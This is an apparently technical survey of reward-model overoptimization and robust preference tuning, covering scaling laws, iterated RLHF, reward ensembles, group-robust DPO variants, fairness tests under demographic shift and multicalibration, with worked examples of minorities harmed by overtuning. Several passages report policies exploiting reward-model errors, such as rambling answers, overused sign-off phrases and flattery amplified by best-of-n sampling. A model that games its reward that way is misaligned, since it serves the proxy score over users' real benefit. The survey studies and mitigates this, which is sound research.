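Smaller changes do limited damage to a max-min guarantee. If no group's reward for any response changes by more than η, no group value changes by more than η. The old max-min policy's lowest group value can then be at most 2η below the best now achievable, because its own minimum may have fallen by η while another policy's rose by η. With rewards between 0 and 1, a change of at most 0.05 leaves the old policy's lowest group value no more than 0.1 below the best achievable. If a group comes to dislike what it used to love, η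 could be close to 1, and the bound then gives that group no protection.

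## Reward-model overoptimization and unequal harm to groups

Even if users, prompts and preferences stay the same, tuning causes response shift. People usually like the new responses better at first, but tuning too far leads to overoptimization, where the true benefit falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers have measured this pattern carefully for average benefit, but there is much less evidence on whether the fall begins earlier for some groups.

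### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking true benefit throughout tuning would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

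They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. One formula fit the gain in gold score for best-of-n sampling, and another fit the gain for reinforcement learning. The lower rows of the table follow from these formulas:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at which the gain peaks | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
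| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is back to zero | α/β | e^(α/β) |

A larger α makes the benefit rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives its largest gain at d = 2, and past d = 4 the responses are worse than the starting model's. The coefficients for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

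Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true benefit plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring responses then selects partly for noise, so each extra point of score adds only half a point of true benefit on average, but the benefit never falls. A reversal needs errors that get worse as responses become less like the training data. For example, a reward model might learn from fairly short answers that longer is better, then give its highest scores to rambling ones. Gao and colleagues think that such errors mostly determine β and that noise lowers α.

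Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training for four passes through the same data did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from tuning than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

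### More data, better judges and repeated training

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a formula for the effect of data. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Their theory treats tuning as a search for the best of many responses whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of N random draws from such a curve is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so the gain can grow only as fast as √(log M), however hard a developer optimizes. It follows that the KL limit should rise in proportion to log M.

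They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Replacing √(log M) with log M worked about as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is uncertain. But both versions fit far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, so extra data brings sharply diminishing returns.

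Better accuracy on a fixed test set may not help either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained reward models to compare stories and write their verdicts as text, then used these judges to tune story-writing policies. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that answered directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings.

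With one reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy tuned with the same judge before any preference training. On the usual Elo scale, a fall of 302 points means the gold judge would pick the policy's stories from its peak over its later ones about 85% of the time. The policy wrote new responses for judging throughout, but this did not prevent the fall because the judge never changed.

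The comparison between types of judge is less certain than it appears from these figures. The reasoning judges were trained differently, and the gold judge answered directly, which may have favored policies tuned by judges that also answered directly. A small follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence for the opposite view, that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well.

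*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization even in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. It also happens with real users' feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model that learned from "love" reactions began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline model to 2.0% with moderate optimization and 2.8% with aggressive optimization.

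One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the tuned policy's responses, retrain the reward model and tune again. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds of reinforcement learning should add βd log k to the final gain if α and β stay the same. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a gold model in place of people. Policies from the first round had negative gold scores past about 200 nats, while those from the fourth stayed positive. Improvements leveled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

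Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted each round from the original model. When they continued from the latest policy instead, the policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Later rounds may therefore not undo harm that a first round does to a minority. New comparisons can correct errors that affect the minority only if its members supply some of those comparisons.

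### How reward-model errors differ between groups

All these experiments measure one average score. Separate studies have looked for differences between groups in existing reward models, without optimizing a policy against them. The most informative is by Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, who used the PRISM ratings. They measured how often each of nine reward models ranked two responses in the same order as the person who rated them. For each attribute, the gap is the difference in agreement between the groups with the highest and lowest rates:

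| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Median gap | Largest gap | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 10.1 points | 16.1 points | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 points | 7.4 points | 11.1 points | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 points | 6.0 points | 8.4 points | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 points | 5.8 points | 8.1 points | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 points | 4.4 points | 5.4 points | 8 |
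| Gender | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 5.6 points | 4 |

Differences by ethnicity, location and religion appeared in nearly every model, so they are probably real. Their size is less certain, because the gap compares the two most extreme groups, and small groups can be extreme by chance. One model had a 10.1-point gap by religion that was not statistically significant. Less consistent ratings from some groups could also explain part of the gap.

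Li and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, but the largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, had the widest gap by religion. Two 7-billion-parameter models built on the same base had noticeably different gaps, so the choice of preference data may matter more than size.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, found more striking differences between eight academic fields, such as physics and economics. They had eight reward models score 2,000 real abstracts from each field, treating each abstract as a response to a request to write one for its paper's title. Average scores differed significantly between fields in every model, with at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differing in each. The gap between the highest and lowest field averages, divided by the overall average, ranged from about 10% to 263% across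 the models.

These results are weak evidence of unequal error, because nobody compared two responses to the same prompt. A reward model could give physics abstracts lower scores and still rank any two responses to the same prompt as physicists would. The percentages also depend on where each model's scores are centered, since an average close to zero inflates any percentage gap. The top-ranked model had a gap of only 12% but the second-strongest statistical evidence of differences between fields, which counts against Song and colleagues' conclusion that the best reward models are also the fairest.

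### An example with two groups

Unequal errors could make a policy pass its peak for one group while it is still improving for another. In an invented example, a majority and a minority use the same policy, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula holds for each group separately. α is 1 for both, but β is 0.25 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. Gains are in standard deviations of each group's true reward, relative to the starting model:

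| Distance d | Best of about | Majority's gain | Minority's gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 0.9375 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 0.9375 | −0.625 | 1.5625 |

Up to d = 1, more optimization helps both groups. From d = 1 to d = 2, the majority gains at the minority's expense, so every policy in that range is Pareto optimal among these policies. A developer who wanted only Pareto optimality could therefore stop at d = 2, where the minority has lost its entire gain. Past d = 2, more optimization hurts both groups, and the minority is worse off than with no tuning. If both groups started from the same value, the max-min choice is d = 1. A developer who kept optimizing because the proxy score was still rising could end up with a lower minimum across groups than the untuned model's, the opposite of what the guarantee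 was meant to ensure.

The difference between the groups is 0.25d², or a quarter of the KL divergence, so it grows steadily with optimization. FARO's drift bound doesn't help detect this growth, because it allows any possible gap once the KL divergence reaches 0.5 nats.

Watching the average would not reveal the problem either. If the minority makes up 10% of users, the average gain rises from 0.725 at d = 1 to 0.9 at d = 2, while the minority loses everything it had gained. The average peaks at d = 1.82, which corresponds to best-of-n sampling with n of about 73. A developer who stopped there would leave the minority with a gain of 0.165, about a third of its peak gain.

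**The unequal values of β are a hypothesis.** No published experiment appears to track each group's true benefit as optimization proceeds. The closest is a synthetic test in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, which includes groups of different sizes and groups whose data contain different responses. It calculates how much true reward each group loses when the policy chooses the response with the highest estimated reward, then reports the loss for the worst-off group. But choosing that response is the end point of optimization, so the test cannot show when each group's benefit peaks. Mukherjee and colleagues' tests of shrinking minorities likewise give the minority's true score after training, but not how that score changed during training.

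### Arguments for and against unequal peaks

The effect of dataset size is the best argument for the hypothesis. If each group has its own reward model, the minority's model learns from fewer comparisons and should be easier to overoptimize. With 1,000 comparisons for the minority and 100,000 for the majority, Aouad and colleagues' formula, ignoring constants, makes the minority's largest achievable gain about 23% smaller than the majority's and its appropriate KL limit 40% lower. The minority would also fall below the threshold Gao and colleagues observed, although newer base models may need less data.

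This argument is weaker when one reward model serves everybody, because the minority can benefit from the majority's data wherever their tastes agree. Where they disagree, a shared model can do worse than chance on the minority's choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues' model did with a ten-to-one majority. Optimizing against such a model's score would probably hurt the minority from the first step (a negative α) rather than only after a peak. More data in the same proportions would not fix this.

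The gaps Li and colleagues measured cannot settle the question because they describe accuracy on responses that people had already rated, whereas β depends on errors that appear as the policy moves away from such responses. If Gao and colleagues' early evidence about held-out loss is right, a group with lower accuracy should also reach its peak sooner, but Raychev and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy may be a poor guide.

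*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism that could harm groups unequally. If a trait is more common among a model's high-scoring responses than among its responses overall, stronger optimization makes the trait more common in the output. Suppose 10% of a model's responses contain flattery and the reward model always scores those higher. Best-of-6 sampling then produces flattery 47% of the time, best-of-20 88%, and best-of-150 almost always. Each increase makes the output worse for users who dislike flattery, even if most users enjoy it. Preference collapse is the opposite effect, in which a kind of response that a minority likes disappears.

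### Reward-model ensembles

A policy that exploits one reward model's mistakes may not fool several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the average
- the lowest of the five
- the average minus a penalty that grows with the disagreement among the five.

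In best-of-n sampling with clean labels, all three methods gave final gold scores about 30% higher than a single reward model. When Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons, the improvement was about 75%. Using the plain average led to overoptimization with the mislabeled data, but using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty did not in either case. In reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final score.

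These results concern the average gold score, and the method does not specifically protect minorities. Reward models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors. If the data mostly reflect the majority's tastes, all five models may overrate a response that the minority dislikes. There is then no disagreement between their scores to penalize, and even the lowest score is too high.

In their test with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues treated the mislabeled comparisons as errors. If 25% of raters really had different tastes, a reward model without group labels could not easily distinguish their choices from such errors, so a method that reduces the influence of noise might also reduce the influence of these raters.

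Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared error matters. Suppose J reward models each have errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the average score's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

If five models have uncorrelated errors, each with variance σ², averaging cuts the error variance to 0.2σ², and the expected disagreement is 0.8σ². With a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average is still 0.84σ², but the expected disagreement is only 0.16σ². Correlated errors therefore make the ensemble look more reliable, because its models disagree less, even though its average is less accurate.

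Afrin and Shihab also prove that choosing the best of K candidates overstates the response's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, excluding any constant error for the prompt, where v bounds the variability of the combined error. If v equals the variance above, five models with unrelated errors make this bound 55% smaller than for a single model, but five with a correlation of 0.8 make it only 8% smaller. Detecting a shared error requires evidence beyond the models' scores, such as ratings from the group it affects, because the scores would not change if every model's error rose and true quality fell by the same amount.

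Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization, and worked better when their members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. But policies could still exploit errors that all the members shared. This is a particular concern when the KL penalty is weak. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of an imperfect reward model grows exponentially as the penalty falls.

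An ensemble could protect a minority better if its members represented different groups, perhaps using minority specialists like those Zhao and colleagues trained for PAFO. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5. Choosing the response whose lowest score is highest selects the second. This requires the groups' scores to be on a common scale, which comparisons alone do not provide.

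It also makes the minority's score decisive whenever it is lowest, so the policy optimizes hardest against the reward model that probably had the least data. Using several reward models for each group could reduce the random part of this error, much as pessimism over confidence sets does, but Coste and colleagues did not test such an ensemble.

### Limits on each reward

Another approach is to stop raising a reward model's score once the score no longer reflects true benefit. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) does this for policies trained with several reward models at once. Each reward model has a target score, and the method adjusts that model's weight during training to keep its score within the useful range. The weights are Lagrange multipliers, like the penalties in FARO.

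The targets come from what Moskovitz and colleagues call proxy points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which compares the method with others, describes one way to find them. A developer trains a policy to maximize the reward model's score without a KL penalty, plots the gold score during training, and finds where it stops improving. The developer then trains a new policy until its reward-model score reaches the first policy's reward-model score at that point.

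In Moskovitz and colleagues' work, each reward model measures an aspect of language quality rather than a group's preferences. If one aspect is factual accuracy and another is fluency, limiting both does not determine whose idea of a good answer the policy follows. A developer could apply the same method with one reward model per group. In the two-group example, the minority's reward model would get a target equal to its score at d = 1. Training could then keep improving responses for the majority only if the minority's score stayed near that target.

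This would protect the minority only if minority members helped set its target. A target based on everyone's average benefit would be at d = 1.82 in the example, well past the minority's peak. Even a correct target has limits, because two policies can have the same score but different true benefits. The target also reflects one path of optimization, and adding the majority's reward could lead the policy to responses where the minority's reward model makes different mistakes.

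Giving the minority a larger share of the optimization could also harm it. *EQPO* (2025) describes a training method for clinical reasoning that, by the paper's calculation, gives a minority group about 9.2 times as much of the optimization budget as the usual method does. That makes sense if the reward is reliable for both groups, but if the reward model learned from few minority comparisons, the minority could sooner reach the point where more optimization makes its outcomes worse.

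### Early stopping

The simplest precaution is to stop tuning before the true benefit falls. A KL penalty has a similar effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve the score at any given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

To choose a stopping point, developers must measure true benefit, and they can usually make only a few such measurements. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) makes this point about methods that adjust a model's output during generation. The shortage is worse for a small group. Suppose a developer collects 200 ratings at each of d = 1 and d = 2, and the minority supplies 10% of them. In the example, the minority's true gain falls by 0.5 between the two points. With 20 minority ratings at each point, the standard error of the measured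 change is 0.32, so chance could easily hide the fall. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 63 minority ratings at each point, or about 630 ratings in total at each point if the developer kept sampling in proportion to group size.

With a shared policy, stopping at d = 1 gives the minority its largest gain but leaves the majority with 0.75 instead of 1.0. Best-of-n sampling can avoid this trade-off. A developer could draw about 6 responses for a minority user and 150 for a majority user, which would give each group its largest gain. This requires knowing which group each user belongs to, and a user assigned to the wrong group could do worse than with a shared stopping point. For example, a minority user who got the best of 150 responses would gain nothing.

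## Training and testing for shift

A developer who expects conditions to change can use robust training (distributionally robust optimization), which looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across a specified set of possible deployment distributions. The guarantee covers only the distributions in that set, so the choice of set matters as much as the training method.

Policies P and Q from the first example illustrate this. If the developer allows for a contested share of up to 20%, the lowest group value is 0.70 for P and 0.68 for Q, so P is the robust choice. If the developer allows for up to 40%, those values fall to 0.60 and 0.66, and Q becomes the robust choice. If the share then stays at 10%, the values for groups A and B will be 0.08 and 0.06 lower under Q than they would have been under P.

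### Preparing for a different group mix

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* applies this idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). The set contains every possible mix of the listed groups, so, as in group DRO, training minimizes

the largest, over groups g, of the average DPO loss on group g's comparisons

The method also adds a label or description of the group to each prompt. The policy can then answer groups differently, but only if the developer knows which group a user belongs to.

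Each update has three steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from all N comparisons. Call its group g, its loss ℓ and the number of comparisons from that group n_g.
2. Multiply the group's weight α_g by e^(ηNℓ/n_g), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters to reduce ℓ, with a step proportional to Nα_g/n_g.

Training draws comparisons from small groups less often, and the factor N/n_g keeps this from reducing their influence. Suppose a minority supplies 100 of 1,000 comparisons and has an average loss of 0.9, while the majority's is 0.5. With η = 0.01 and equal starting weights, the minority's weight would reach about 60% after 100 steps and 88% after 500 if the losses stayed the same. In practice, the minority's loss should fall as its weight grows.

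The researchers prove that the worst group's training loss approaches the best achievable loss at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which they obtain by training only the last layer of the network. It covers only training loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found with group DRO that training loss can be a poor guide to a small group's test results.

In their main test on real data, the researchers tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response to each question was the country's most common answer, and the rejected response was a random other answer. Over five runs, the robust method gave the worst-off country a lower loss and higher accuracy than the same training without group weights. It did this by giving more weight to two countries whose answers the model predicted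 badly before preference tuning. If the group numbers follow the order in which the countries are listed, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data of the five, so this would show that a model can predict a group's answers badly even when the group isn't small.

A group's loss can be high even when training cannot lower it. Suppose group A's members agree on 95% of choices and group B's on only 60%. Even a perfect model of their choices would have a loss of 0.20 for A and 0.67 for B. The objective counts only the larger loss, so the model's loss for A could also rise to 0.67, almost as bad as guessing, without making the objective worse. Minimizing the worst group's loss is therefore different from maximizing the lowest group value.

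This set is also less useful than its size suggests. A change in the group mix alone doesn't change any group's value, so a max-min policy is already safe against it. Changes within groups are the greater danger.

### Sets for prompts and labels

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, adds two kinds of change within groups. Its objective is to minimize

the largest, over allowed group weights ω, of Σ ω_g × (the highest average loss for group g over allowed prompts and labels)

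The developer sets a limit, called a radius, for each kind of change. The group radius is the largest share of the total weight that can move from some groups to others. With a radius of 0.2, for example, a group that supplies 3% of the data can have a weight of at most 23%.

The label radius ρ is the largest probability with which any recorded choice might be reversed. Write M for the DPO margin, which is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and φ(M) = log(1 + e^(−M)) for the usual loss. If a choice is reversed with probability ε, the expected loss is

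(1 − ε)φ(M) + εφ(−M) = φ(M) + εM

because φ(−M) − φ(M) = M. When M is positive, the worst case is ε = ρ, and when M is negative, it is ε = 0. The robust loss is therefore

φ(M) + ρ × max(M, 0)

Ordinary DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the margin. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ) when ρ is below one half. For ρ = 0.05 this margin is 2.94, which gives the recorded choice a probability of 95%. The penalty makes the model less confident but never leads it to favor the rejected response. If a group changes its mind about a pair, TPO will still favor the old choice, but by a smaller margin.

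For prompts, TPO alters the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token of the prompt inside the model. Training alternates between three stages:

1. Shift each prompt's embedding a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, leaving both responses unchanged.
2. Raise the weights of the groups with the highest losses, within the group radius.
3. Update the policy to reduce the weighted loss, including the label penalty.

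The prompt set includes rewordings but not a new mix of topics, which is the change that reversed the ranking of P and Q. Jian and Yang's formula lets embeddings move but does not let the response pairs change, so each pair keeps its original share of the group's data. A developer could cover a new mix of topics by listing each group's contested prompts as a separate group. P's lowest value would then be 0.3 and Q's 0.6, so the robust choice would be Q, which gives both groups at least 0.6 whatever the share of contested prompts.

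Jian and Yang also prove that, with enough data, training finds parameters close to the ideal ones for their robust objective. Their bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The bound is very loose. With 1,000 features, six groups, β = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and feature and parameter vectors no longer than 1, the smallest group would need more than 20 billion comparisons for the bound to be informative.

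### TPO's results under shift

Jian and Yang built their benchmark from short social-media texts. A language model wrote eight completions for the first few words of each text, and a reward model scored the completions for fear and anger. The highest- and lowest-scoring completions became the preferred and rejected responses. In the training data, fear counted for 80% of the score and anger for 20%. A clustering algorithm sorted the examples into six groups, each containing between 3% and 40% of the data.

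They then tested four shifts. The group shift made the six groups equal in size. The prompt shift replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, choosing from a list of six words such as "happy" and "afraid". The preference shift reversed the importance of fear and anger, and the combined shift made all three changes. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, averaged over three runs. WDPO and Dr.DPO are earlier robust methods.

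| Method | No shift | Group | Prompt | Preference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.78% | 76.15% | 76.98% | 78.16% | 76.40% |
| Dr.DPO | 81.36% | 77.06% | 76.84% | 75.86% | 75.22% |
| WDPO | 84.13% | 78.90% | 82.20% | 81.46% | 78.76% |
| TPO, group part only | 77.27% | 76.76% | 78.28% | 79.24% | 76.11% |
| TPO, label part only | 78.28% | 77.98% | 79.75% | 79.99% | 76.11% |
| TPO, prompt part only | 83.77% | 80.43% | 81.05% | 83.03% | 79.65% |
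| TPO, all parts | 85.12% | 81.65% | 82.56% | 82.34% | 79.94% |

TPO has the highest worst-group accuracy under the combined shift, but this is 5.2 points lower than its result without shift. DPO falls by only 1.4 points, so TPO loses about half of its 7.3-point lead over DPO. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also grows from 1.8 to 5.3 points for TPO, while it shrinks from 9.1 to 6.2 for DPO. As a result, TPO goes from being much more even across groups than DPO to only slightly more even.

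Some of these drops may not come from shift. Changing only group sizes can't change a model's accuracy within a group, yet worst-group accuracy under the group shift is 3.5 points lower for TPO and 5.2 points lower for WDPO. The most likely explanation is that the two test sets contain different examples, some of them harder. It is therefore safer to compare methods on the same test set than to compare one method's results across test sets.

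The prompt part accounts for nearly all of TPO's advantage. Used alone, it comes within 0.3 points of the full method under the combined shift, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs, and it does slightly better under the preference shift. It also raises worst-group accuracy by 6 points without any shift, so its benefit looks more like the one Sagawa and colleagues got from regularization than a special resistance to shift.

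The group part alone barely differs from DPO. One reason could be its radius, which Jian and Yang chose from values of up to 0.2. Moving from the training proportions to equal groups shifts 32% of the total weight, so the test was outside every set they tried. The label radius was also at most 0.2, so the label set excluded any pair whose preferred response switched under the preference shift. The benchmark therefore measures how TPO performs under shifts larger than its guarantee covers. Jian and Yang also chose the radii by average accuracy on data without shift, which does not reward protecting the worst-off group.

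Results for other models are mixed:

| Model | DPO, no shift | DPO, combined | TPO, no shift | TPO, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 77.78% | 76.40% | 85.12% | 79.94% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 86.19% | 82.61% | 87.55% | 83.19% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 77.48% | 71.99% | 78.12% | 73.26% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 84.04% | 80.83% | 88.56% | 84.72% |

TPO is ahead in every row, but for LLaMA-3.2-1B its lead under the combined shift is only 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Jian and Yang do not report this variation for the 3-billion-parameter models. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, the robust training methods WDPO and Dr.DPO both had lower worst-group accuracy than plain DPO, with and without the combined shift.

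These experiments provide little evidence about preference groups. The six groups are clusters of similar texts, and one reward model judged them all by the same standard, so the groups' preferences did not conflict. The models are small, and replacing one word with a synonym is a mild prompt shift. The benchmark measures how accurately a model ranks two existing responses, so it does not test response shift, which TPO leaves out.

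### Robustness to noise and to mixed sources

The earlier methods in Jian and Yang's comparison use different sets. WDPO and a related method, KLDPO, allow the whole distribution of comparisons to change up to a fixed distance, without separating groups, prompts and labels. Dr.DPO and rDPO are designed for noisy data, such as comparisons with the wrong choice recorded. When Jian and Yang reversed 10% to 40% of the training labels, every method became less accurate. rDPO was the most accurate when the reversals were random, and TPO was when many reversals targeted the clearest preferences.

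*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses data that mix human responses with responses written by language models. Many robust methods give each example a weight proportional to e^(ℓ/λ), where ℓ is its loss and λ controls how cautious the method is. With λ = 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts about 12 times as much as one with a loss of 0.5, so a few mislabeled examples can dominate training. The paper's method, DoRA, trains a classifier to estimate how closely each response resembles those people prefer, and multiplies the loss by a factor based on that estimate. If the factor is 0.2 for the high-loss example and 1 for the other, the high-loss example counts about a fifth as much as the other.

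This correction could harm a minority. A model tuned mostly on the majority's choices has high losses on the minority's comparisons, and a classifier trained on everyone's preferred responses may rate the minority's favorites as atypical. DoRA would then reduce the influence of the comparisons that a worst-group method would emphasize. Zhu and colleagues reported only average results, which do not test this. They state that DoRA lost head-to-head judgments least often of the robust methods they compared, which is true for Llama-3.1-8B (20.9%, against 22.9% for rDPO) but not for Mistral-7B (21.4%, against 20.0% for rDPO).

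### A fairness test for a changed population

Robust training makes good worst-case performance more likely but does not guarantee it in the finished model. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) add a test that a model must pass before release in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*. Their method, Shifty, trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper limit on the model's unfairness after the shift. If that limit is above the developer's tolerance, Shifty returns "no solution found" instead of the model.

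The developer must name a demographic attribute whose proportions may change and give either the new proportions or a range for each. Shifty then reweights the test data to match the new proportions. If given ranges, it searches within them for the proportions that give the highest limit.

Suppose a developer wants a reward model to misrank no more than 30% of group B's comparisons. In the test data, older people supply 20% of those comparisons, and the model misranks 40% of theirs. Younger people supply the other 80%, and the model misranks 20% of theirs. The overall error rate is 24%. If the developer expects older people to supply up to 60% of the comparisons, it gives older people's comparisons a weight of 3 and younger people's a weight of 0.5. The error rate is then 32%, which is above the limit.

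With 500 comparisons from group B, the upper 95% limit is 27% without the shift and 38% with it. The reward model passes an ordinary test but fails Shifty's. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on the 100 comparisons from older people. Restoring the original precision would take about 3.6 times as much data.

The guarantee assumes that only the proportions change, and that people within each category of the attribute bring the same kinds of cases, with the same outcomes, as before. In preference data, older members of group B must ask the same questions and have the same tastes after launch. Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail if this assumption is wrong or the true proportions fall outside the stated range. Their implementation also uses Student's t-test, which is only approximate for small samples of this kind.

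Researchers tested Shifty on US income records and on the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students. Existing methods sometimes broke their fairness limits after a shift, while Shifty's models did not. With enough data, Shifty rarely failed to return a model. The researchers created the shifts by resampling one population, so their main assumption held by design.

A model can pass such a test and still be less fair than it could be. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compares Shifty with a method that alters the data before training. Even when Shifty was given the exact test distribution, it reduced unfairness only from 0.048 to 0.024 in the most favorable of four comparisons and from 0.187 to 0.162 in the least favorable. The other method produced fairer models, because Shifty could only choose among candidates trained on the original data.

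Another approach uses unlabeled data from the new setting. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, if only the groups' base rates change, a developer can estimate the new fairness gap from this data. In the earlier example, a developer who saw the classifier start to flag 50% of group B could use its known error rates to calculate that the group's base rate had risen to 50%. Asiaee and Aryan's algorithm uses such estimates to reset the decision thresholds. Like their result on equalized odds, this could help with thumbs-up ratings but not with comparisons.

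### Multicalibration

Shifty needs to know which attribute will change. Multicalibration instead prepares one predictor for many possible changes at once. In 2022, Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability*, defined a predictor p as multicalibrated for a collection of functions C if

|average of c(x) × (y − p(x))| ≤ α for every c in C

Here x is an input, y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. If c is 1 for contested prompts and 0 for all others, the condition limits the predictor's average error on contested prompts. The training algorithm repeatedly looks for a function in C that violates the condition and corrects the predictions until it finds none. A stronger version requires the errors to average out separately at each level of prediction.

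The connection with shift takes only a few lines. Let ω(x) again be the ratio of input x's frequency in the new setting to its frequency in the old one. If people's responses to the same input have not changed, then

- the new average outcome is the old average of ω(x) × y
- the new average prediction is the old average of ω(x) × p(x)
- the difference between them is the old average of ω(x) × (y − p(x)).

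When ω is one of the functions in C, multicalibration keeps this difference within α, even if the developer doesn't know which ω will occur. Kim and colleagues call this property universal adaptability. Formally, it means that the predictor's error in any new population is at most a small amount above that of propensity scoring, a standard method that reweights old data separately for each new population.

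Suppose a model predicts how often group B will prefer one policy's responses to another's. Its estimates are 18 points too high on contested prompts, which make up 10% of the data, and 2 points too low on the rest. The errors cancel, so the model looks accurate on average. If contested prompts rise to 40% of the data, its average estimate becomes 6 points too high. A multicalibrated model would have had to correct the error on contested prompts before the shift.

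The tolerance applies to the whole dataset, which weakens the protection for rare cases. With α = 0.01, a category that makes up 1% of the data could have an error of any size. The predictor also estimates averages, such as a group's win rate, and does not identify the fairest policy.

Universal adaptability fails under preference shift because it requires the relationship between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this requirement by using functions of both inputs and labels.

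The bound covers response shift only if C contains functions that weight responses as the tuned policy does. C could conceivably contain them for best-of-n sampling, at least when the ratings are of single responses from the starting model. Picking the best of 16 responses makes no response more than 16 times as likely as before, so the error is at most 16α if C contains the same weighting divided by 16. Strong reinforcement learning can make some responses thousands of times more likely, which would make the bound useless.

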